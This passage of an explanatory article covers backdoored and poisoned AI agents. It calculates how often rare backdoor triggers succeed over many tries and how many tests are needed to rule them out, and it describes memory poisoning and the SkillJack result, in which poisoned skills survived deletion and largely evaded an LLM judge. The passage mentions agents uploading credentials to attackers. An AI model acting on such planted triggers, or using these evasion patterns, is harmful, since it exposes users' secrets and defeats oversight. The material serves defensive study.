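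Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the damage from attacks that the monitor misses. Microsoft advises giving agents only the access they need, running the code they write in an isolated environment, restricting their outgoing network connections and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. A rule that lets an agent contact only a few approved addresses would stop an upload to an attacker's server, regardless of what triggered it. The film classifier takes no actions to restrict, so its owner would instead have to compare a sample of its answers with those of people or an unpoisoned model.

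### How low the success rate has to be

A backdoor that works only occasionally can still be dangerous. After clean training, the one in Zhan and colleagues' 30B agent worked in 7% of tests. Suppose an attacker can place the trigger in 50 different code repositories that such an agent will read. If the tries are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.07)⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

One success may be enough, since a single upload can contain every key the agent can reach. To keep the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries below 5%, the company would have to reduce the success rate per try to about 0.1%.

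Real attempts may not be independent. If the backdoor always worked in 7% of repositories and never in the others, 50 attempts on one repository would still give an attacker only a 7% chance of success. The attacker can avoid much of this problem by targeting dissimilar repositories. Zhan and colleagues ran each of their 100 test situations once, so their results don't show how much repeating the same situation would help an attacker.

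Now suppose that the company repairs the agent and the trigger fails in all of 100 tests. If the true success rate is p, the probability of such a result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

The company can then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. But at a rate of 3%, an attacker with 50 tries would have a 78% chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 tests without a success.

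Even 3,000 tests would cover only the trigger and the kinds of task that the company tried. In Zhan and colleagues' 3B agent, the attack failed in all 100 tests with the trigger at the earliest possible point, but it still worked in 7 or 8 of 100 with the trigger at random points. A tester who used only the earliest point would have reported an upper limit of 3%, less than half the success rate at random points.

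Both calculations suit behaviour that an unpoisoned model would almost never show, such as sending credentials to a stranger. They don't suit the film classifier, because it calls 5% of bad reviews "positive" through ordinary error. Given 50 bad reviews, even an unpoisoned classifier would make at least one such mistake 92% of the time. For the classifier, the company has to compare the error rate with Q to the rate without it, using enough reviews to detect a small difference.

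### Poison stored outside the weights

Replacing a model doesn't help if the poison is in something the model reads. Many assistants save notes about their users and consult them in later conversations. Microsoft uses the term "AI memory poisoning" for attacks that insert unauthorised instructions or false facts into these notes. The assistant then treats the inserted text as the user's own preferences. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists this as a separate technique.

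Deleting the poisoned notes may not be enough either. Some agents turn records of their past work into skills, which are saved procedures they can reuse on other tasks. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) added poisoned records to the material that two such systems, SkillX and Anything2Skill, learn from. The systems turned these records into harmful skills, which they stored separately. When the researchers deleted the original records, 80% of the attacks that worked through skills still succeeded.

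Converting a record into a skill also made the attack harder to recognise. A language model judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records but only 11.4% of the skills that SkillX wrote from them. When Anything2Skill processed the records as documents, the share flagged fell from 100% to 44.4%. A company that screens new records but not the resulting skills would therefore miss the attack in the form that lasts.

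For the 80% figure, Ying and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the system selected a skill for a task and their detectors flagged that skill. They did not measure damage to a live system, so the figure doesn't show how many attacks would have caused harm. This method can also miss attacks, because a harmful skill that fooled the detectors would not count. All the tests used one language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, so the rates could be different with another.

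An agent's developer could make cleanup possible by logging which records each skill came from. Deleting a suspicious record would then also delete every skill based on it, and the agent could rebuild the useful ones from the remaining records. Without that information, it may be safest to discard the whole skill library.

Poison can also move from stored material into the model's weights. If the company fine-tunes its next model on logs of the agent's work, those logs may include actions that a poisoned skill caused. *Malice in Agentland* showed that training on recordings of a misled agent can plant a backdoor in a model. The company should check the agent's memory and skill library before collecting new training data from it.

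When an agent misbehaves, its owner can locate the problem by testing the model and its stored material separately in an isolated environment. The owner first runs the suspect model with an empty memory and no saved skills, then runs a trusted model with the suspect memory and skills. Misbehaviour in the first run points to the weights, and in the second to the stored material. If both runs look normal, the cause may be a combination of the two, such as a saved note that contains the trigger for a backdoor in the weights.
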